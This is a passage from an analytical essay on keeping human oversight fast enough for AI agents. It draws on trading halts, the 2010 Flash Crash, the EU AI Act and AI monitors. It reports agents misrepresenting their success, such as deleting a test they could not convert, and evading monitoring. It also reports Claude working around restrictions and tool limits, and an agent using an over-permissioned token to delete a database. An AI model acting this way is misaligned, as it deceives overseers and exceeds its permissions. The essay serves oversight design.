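The first premise holds when a person watches the agent work, but not under strict approval, where the agent waits for the person's decision. It holds for later review only if the agent is still working or its mistakes are still spreading. Many users turn approval off, which reduces how much these exceptions limit the argument.

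The second premise has the best evidence, though over a narrow range. Speeds differed by a factor of four in the runner task and three in the water plant, whereas an agent may act a hundred times faster than its overseer. People who cannot keep up with a fourfold increase will not keep up with such an agent, so the direction of the effect is safe to assume. How people will adapt is less certain. Kerstholt's participants kept much the same strategy at every speed, but experienced users of Claude Code seem to stop following individual actions and watch for signs of trouble.

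The third premise is the weakest as a general claim, because the time people have to intervene depends on how soon an action does harm that nobody can prevent, not on how fast the agent acts. The PocketOS deletion left people almost no time, but Sumner's agents wrote code very quickly and people still had days to correct it.

The fourth premise could be wrong in either direction. Professional programmers know their systems better than a student knows a simulated runner, and they have tools for testing and undoing changes. But the runner's trouble appeared on a single graph that participants watched continuously, while an agent's mistake may be one line in a long log that nobody has open. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2 per cent of 8,600 real programming sessions. Microworlds such as the fire and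 runner simulations have no equivalent of this, so they may make oversight look easier than it is.

The microworld results therefore apply best to an overseer watching a running agent whose actions take effect quickly. They support the prediction that such overseers will do worse as agents speed up, but an engineer cannot use them to estimate how much worse.

### Matching the speed of irreversible harm

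One objection is that overseers do not need to keep up with agents as long as they act before harm becomes irreversible, and that most of what an agent does is easy to undo.

This is largely correct, and it applies in every other case too, since a fire chief does not have to keep pace with each spark. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share held for the agent in the backlog example, it would take about five irreversible actions an hour. Reviewing them at 3 minutes each would take about 14 minutes, compared with 90 minutes under the original filter.

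The five irreversible actions are hard to identify. A filter that catches 99 per cent of irreversible actions but also flags 5 per cent of the others would produce about 35 flags an hour, and only one in seven would be for an irreversible action. Reviewing those flags would take 104 minutes, so the backlog would return even though irreversible actions are rare. In Anthropic's study, Claude itself judged which actions were irreversible, without seeing everything that happened outside the exchange.

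Similar commands can also differ in how much time they leave for someone to reverse them. When the PocketOS agent acted, a customer who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but there was no such delay when a program sent the same request directly. An overseer who knew only the website would have thought the deletion was reversible and might not have hurried to intervene. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that direct deletions would have the same 48-hour delay.

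A long period for undoing a mistake helps only if someone discovers the mistake before the period ends. With detection as slow as in the Philadelphia case, 48 hours would not have helped. Reversibility and monitoring therefore have to be judged together. If an owner checks an agent's log once a week, the agent's actions need to stay reversible for more than a week.

Reversible actions can also add up to something hard to reverse. If an agent enters the wrong price in an online shop at nine in the morning, anyone can correct it in seconds, but by evening hundreds of customers may have bought at that price. Anthropic examined the actions of its outside customers' agents one at a time, so its 0.8 per cent figure cannot capture this kind of harm. The figure also leaves out the disruption that recovery can involve. PocketOS, for example, eventually got its data back but still had the outage.

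The objection is correct that an agent's actions per second don't measure how dangerous it is. But the speed mismatch remains when an action takes effect immediately, or when people would have had time to respond but learn of the action too late.

### Pausing an agent and asking it to explain

Agents also differ from fires in that an overseer can stop them and ask what they are doing. Kerstholt's participants would have saved many more runners with a pause button, since a pause stops the system for as long as the overseer wants. For an agent working on its own copy of some code, pausing may completely solve the problem of speed.

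Pausing an agent is less effective when its actions affect other systems or people. A pause does not recall a sent email, and it may not stop a job that the agent has started on another computer. Stopping halfway through a task can make things worse, for instance if only half of a company's records have moved to a new database. Someone also has to decide to pause, and Knight Capital's staff kept looking for the cause of the problem instead.

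Agents can pause themselves without the overseer having to notice anything. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In most of the behaviour its October report describes, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. Fortune quotes Anthropic as calling this "persistence".

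Asking an agent to explain itself could shorten diagnosis, which is often the slowest part of a decision cycle. A fire chief has to infer why a unit is not moving, whereas an overseer can ask the agent and get an answer in seconds. This helps only if the answer comes in time. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the PocketOS agent admitted to guessing and skipping verification, but only after the database had been deleted.

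An agent's answer also has to be true. Zhang found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of sessions. In one, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. At that rate, an overseer who relied on the agents' reports in 50 sessions would have a 64 per cent chance of meeting at least one such case, if sessions are independent.

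An honest answer can also mislead if the overseer asks too early, as some of Kerstholt's participants found with the runner. An agent that has not yet found the access token can truthfully report that it is fixing a minor problem. An overseer who relies on explanations would have to ask again as the work changes and compare the answers with the log, and each check adds to the required time.

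## Ways to bring system speed and human decision time back into line

A designer can correct a speed mismatch by giving people more time to respond, reducing the time they need, having them decide before trouble starts, or leaving the fast reaction to another machine.

| What changes | Remedies | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have more time | rate limits, holding periods, automatic pauses, actions that can be undone | delays useful work too | nobody uses the extra time, or one action does all the damage |
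| People need less time | prepared responses, a single stop command | unnecessary stops | people hesitate to stop the system, or it has no safe state to stop in |
| People decide earlier | permissions, limits set in advance | rules out some useful tasks | nobody foresaw the situation |
| A machine reacts | automatic shut-offs, AI monitors | people must test and maintain the machine | it misses the harm or reacts badly to other machines |

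### Slowing actions down

A rate limit caps how many actions a system can take in a given period. If every faulty action does about the same damage, then

total harm = actions per hour × harm per action × hours until someone stops the system.

Suppose a company's agent issues refunds, the company can tolerate 20 wrong ones, and staff need an hour to notice a fault and stop it. A limit of 20 refunds an hour keeps the loss tolerable without anyone having to react faster. But when 50 customers have a genuine claim in the same hour, 30 of them have to wait.

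Rate limits help when harm builds up over many actions, as with wrong prices or runaway trades, but not when a single action does all the damage. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with one command, which even a limit of one command an hour would have allowed.

With a holding period, the system accepts a command but waits before carrying it out, so that someone can cancel it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is an example. The period has to be longer than people take to notice a mistake, and it creates a queue:

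commands waiting = commands per hour × hours held.

If irreversible actions are delayed by 48 hours, an agent that takes five an hour will have 240 waiting at any time. A reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each action needs 15 minutes an hour to check them as they arrive, but 12 hours to check all 240 if they pile up.

A holding period is also a form of dead time, so a person or an agent that does not know about it may send the same command again. It also delays corrections. For example, a company that has published customers' records by mistake needs to delete them immediately, which a two-day holding period would prevent.

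Reversible actions can take effect at once because someone can undo them later. Undoing them requires a copy of the earlier state that the agent cannot reach, unlike the backups at PocketOS.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

An automatic pause stops a system when some measurement crosses a threshold, so people get extra time to decide even if nobody has noticed the trouble. The best-known example comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures trading, published their findings that September in the main report of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

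The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager started to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The same firm had earlier needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

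The 9 per cent rule tied the limit on selling to trading volume, so the limit loosened as the market sped up. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

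The FOW trade-press article *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Investors reducing their holdings, rather than trading in and out, had sold about 80,000 in total, while those increasing theirs had bought about 50,000. Buying was ten times its usual level and selling was thirteen times.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased and interest in buying had grown. Prices steadied and then began to rise.

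CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in defending its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim, and so does the later selling by the fund manager's program. The program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. Its selling therefore cannot explain the fall by itself, and other traders must have become more willing to buy. Some of them might have returned anyway because prices were so low, and a single event cannot show how much further the market would have fallen without the pause.

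Nobody could have worked out what was wrong with the market in five seconds. Drivers take almost three seconds just to touch the controls after an alert. The pause probably worked by interrupting a cycle in which trading programs reacted to one another, and by giving those programs and a few alert traders time to place new orders. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee concluded the pause had worked well that day, but that members thought five seconds could be too short after major news. People would need longer to understand the news than programs need to replace their orders.

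The pause in futures did not protect individual shares. Many trading firms had systems that stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. This was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Sellers' orders then met "stub quotes", placeholder offers at prices nobody had expected to trade at, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments before.

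Pausing one part of a system can therefore make things worse for the parts that keep running. An overseer who pauses one AI agent in a group could cause similar trouble if the others depend on its work and do not know it has stopped. After the crash, the SEC avoided this problem by stopping everyone at once. Under a rule it approved that June, every American exchange had to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

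### Do trading halts calm markets?

The United States also has market-wide halts, which stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close. This gives people time to read the news and reconsider. But traders know the threshold, and those who fear being unable to sell during a halt may rush to sell before it. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold seems to draw prices towards it.

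*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market mathematically, with and without a trading halt. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares have to sell before a halt because they could not adjust their positions during it. As the price nears the threshold for a halt, it swings more widely and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. The paper reports that market data support these predictions. An earlier summary of the work, in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), adds that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation and how much is investors sharing risk, which a halt prevents.

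Circuit breakers halted American stock markets four times in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. After the halts, on average, returns stabilised, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, however, found that prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider in the first moments after reopening. It also found that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

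These findings can both be true, because a market can be calmer than it was just before a halt and still be more volatile than it would have been without one. The less favourable study estimated the effect of the halts themselves, using a comparison designed to remove movements that would have happened anyway. Four halts in one month of a pandemic are also a very small sample.

China's experience was much worse. Its market-wide circuit breaker, introduced in January 2016, stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7 per cent. On 7 January, shares reached the second threshold within about two minutes of reopening, and the authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening, in its first week. In *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, Wong, Kong and Li used these rare events to study the magnet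 effect, for which they thought there was little existing evidence.

The distance between the thresholds probably mattered. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop Chinese investors from selling until the next day. In the United States, the second threshold is a fall of 13 per cent, six points beyond the first, and it triggers only another 15-minute halt. On balance, the evidence favours short halts and widely spaced thresholds, but it is too limited to show how far apart the thresholds should be.

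How much a trading halt helps also depends on why prices are falling. In the Flash Crash, prices fell mainly because of how traders and their programs were interacting, so an interruption could help. In March 2020, there was a real reason for shares to be worth less. A halt gives people time to think about bad news but doesn't change it. Chen asked MIT Sloan whether it had been necessary to pause the market so often during "a major fundamental shock".

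A magnet effect is possible only when the system being controlled can anticipate the threshold. A forest fire can't, so drawing a trigger line on a map doesn't make it spread faster. An AI agent that knows it will have to stop after a hundred deletions could, in principle, combine several deletions into one command, much as Claude used link shorteners to get around the limits of its web tool.

### Prepared responses and a single stop command

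People need less time when they have done some of the work beforehand, like the students who moved their firefighting units into position before a fire started. Memorised procedures help in the same way, but only once a person knows which one applies, and the 737 MAX crews had difficulty working that out.

A single stop command shortens the required time further because the person doesn't have to diagnose the problem before acting. The person only has to notice that something is wrong and give the command, and the system has to halt. Knight Capital could have avoided most of its loss this way.

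Stopping the system is worthwhile at much lower levels of suspicion than people might expect, and the same rule applies to sending a large force to a fire. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $1,000 in lost work and a missed fault costs $99,000. The overseer should then stop the system whenever the probability of a fault is above 1 per cent, even though 99 out of 100 stops made at that threshold will be unnecessary.

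Few organisations would be pleased with an employee who often stopped a system unnecessarily. But if managers question every unnecessary stop, staff will start looking for proof before they act, which adds the time for diagnosis back into the required time. A written rule helps because it lets staff stop a system without having to defend the decision afterwards.

A stop command also works only if the system has a safe state to enter, which a reactor has and an aircraft in flight does not. An AI agent moving a company's records may have to finish or reverse the current batch before it can stop safely.

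### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made a stop command part of its law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

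- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The safe-state requirement deals with the main weakness of a stop command. But Article 14 does not specify how quickly a person must be able to notice a problem or stop the system, or require anyone to compare that time with how soon harm could occur. A provider of a high-risk AI system could therefore install a working stop button that nobody could press in time. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have to show that crews can complete the actions safety depends on in the time available.

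The word "effectively" may partly fill this gap, since a person who always reacts too late is not overseeing the system in any useful sense. Article 14 also makes the necessary oversight depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and a regulator could reasonably consider speed under all three. The European Commission must publish guidelines on applying this part of the law, and they would be a natural place to address response times.

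Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

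Even then, Article 14 will not cover many AI agents. A programming agent like the one at PocketOS would not normally count as high-risk, even if it can delete a database very quickly.

### Deciding before the system starts

Overseers can also decide what a system may do before it acts, taking as long as they need, and leave a machine to enforce the decision. Limits on totals, unlike limits on rates, work at any speed. An agent with a budget of $500 can lose no more than $500, whether it spends the money in a week or in a tenth of a second. Limits on totals are therefore most valuable where the mismatch between system speed and human decision time is greatest.

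The Flash Crash shows the damage a missing limit can do. Whoever set up the fund manager's program could have given it a lowest acceptable price or a minimum time for the sale. Instead, they chose a limit that rose with the volume of trading. A limit meant to restrain a fast system has to be a fixed number, or at least one that the system's own activity cannot raise.

Restricting permissions works similarly, by removing some actions altogether. Anthropic did this when it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. An agent with no connection cannot send a false tip to the police, even if nobody is watching. But the restriction also prevents evaluators from seeing how the agent would behave on real websites, which some evaluations are meant to test.

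Advance decisions fail when people have not foreseen what the system will encounter. The PocketOS agent found a token that gave it wider permissions than its owner believed it had. Limits also loosen with use, because people have a reason to relax a limit that blocks legitimate work, but few have a reason to tighten it again. The Claude Code users who turned off permission checks also made an advance decision, in favor of speed.

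### Letting another automated system react

When only a few seconds are available, another machine may be all that can react fast enough, as with automatic responses to TCAS commands. The equivalent for AI agents is a monitor, often another AI model, that checks what an agent is doing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from blocking an action before it takes effect. Monitoring after the fact helps people notice a problem sooner, but a person still has to respond. With blocking, no one has to react at the system's speed, but some harmless work is also stopped.

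An automated monitor changes the human task from watching the agent to deciding whether to trust the monitor. People can make that decision without time pressure, by giving the monitor test cases and counting how many it misses. If it catches all of 300 independent harmful cases, its true miss rate on cases of that kind is probably below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The restriction to similar cases is serious, because the agent might do something nobody thought to test, or behave differently when it detects a test.

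METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined how good the evidence for such safeguards is at one leading company. Anthropic's August report covered the risk that misaligned models, which have aims their developers did not intend, could do catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that the company's report rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in the previous report.

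Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

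METR's review was fairly limited. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions. For its March review of an earlier model, METR (2026) had also used its own measurements of what the model could do. But the October reviewers had no incentive to understate how good Anthropic's evidence was, and seeing more of that evidence lowered their opinion of the monitoring.

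If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve, unless the monitors improve as well. An overseer who relies on a monitor to react quickly should therefore also keep limits that do not depend on it, to bound the loss when the monitor misses something.

### For and against slowing systems down

The great advantage of slowing a system is that it can work even when nobody knows what will go wrong. Limits work only if their designers anticipated the problem, and monitors only if they can detect it, while a delay gives people time to deal with whatever happens. Slowing the system also fits the microworld experiments, which found that people can speed up only a little. Where harm is permanent, the downside of an hour's delay is known and modest, and the loss it prevents may have no upper bound.

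A delay is worth having when

p × s × L > d,

where p is the chance that an action would do serious harm, s the chance that someone would use the delay to prevent it, L the loss and d the cost of delaying one action. Suppose one action in 100,000 would cause a $1 million loss, someone would catch half of these in time, and each delay costs $2. The delay then saves $5 per action on average and is worth its cost. If overseers are so inattentive that they catch only one in ten, it saves $1 and is a waste of money. Slowing a system down is therefore a good idea only when someone is going to use the extra time.

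The total effect of delay is easy to underestimate because it slows every action, including the great majority that are harmless. Bun's 11-day translation, for example, would have taken more than a year if the agents had waited for one person to read each line. When work is reversible and good automatic tests exist, slowing it down wastes a lot of time and adds little safety.

Slowing a system down is harder when rivals don't slow down too. A trading firm that waits while others trade gets worse prices, and a company whose agents ask permission may lose customers to one whose agents don't. A similar argument arises over the pace of AI development. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a critic who complained, among other things, that the company had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answers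 that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier.

This argument holds only when one competitor slows down alone. The 2010 rule on share trading applied to every American exchange, so none could gain business by staying open. Common rules are possible when a regulator can see who is breaking them and has authority over all the important participants. They are much harder to arrange between countries. Criminals will not follow them, so a company whose network is under automated attack cannot rely on such rules to give it time to approve a response.

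Delay can also do harm in an emergency. When an aircraft is on a collision course, a fire is spreading or a network is under attack, the danger grows while people deliberate, and a compulsory pause would take away time they badly need. The argument for delay is weakest in these cases, because the effects of waiting cannot be undone either.

A designer can avoid some of the harm that delays cause by delaying only the actions that add risk. Deleting a database can wait 48 hours, but stopping an agent or restoring a backup should involve no delay. Trading halts are not selective in this way, because they block the buyers who would steady the market as well as the sellers. Some actions reduce one risk and add another. Disconnecting a hospital's computers keeps an intruder out but also cuts doctors off from their patients' records, so someone has to decide beforehand whether to delay that command.
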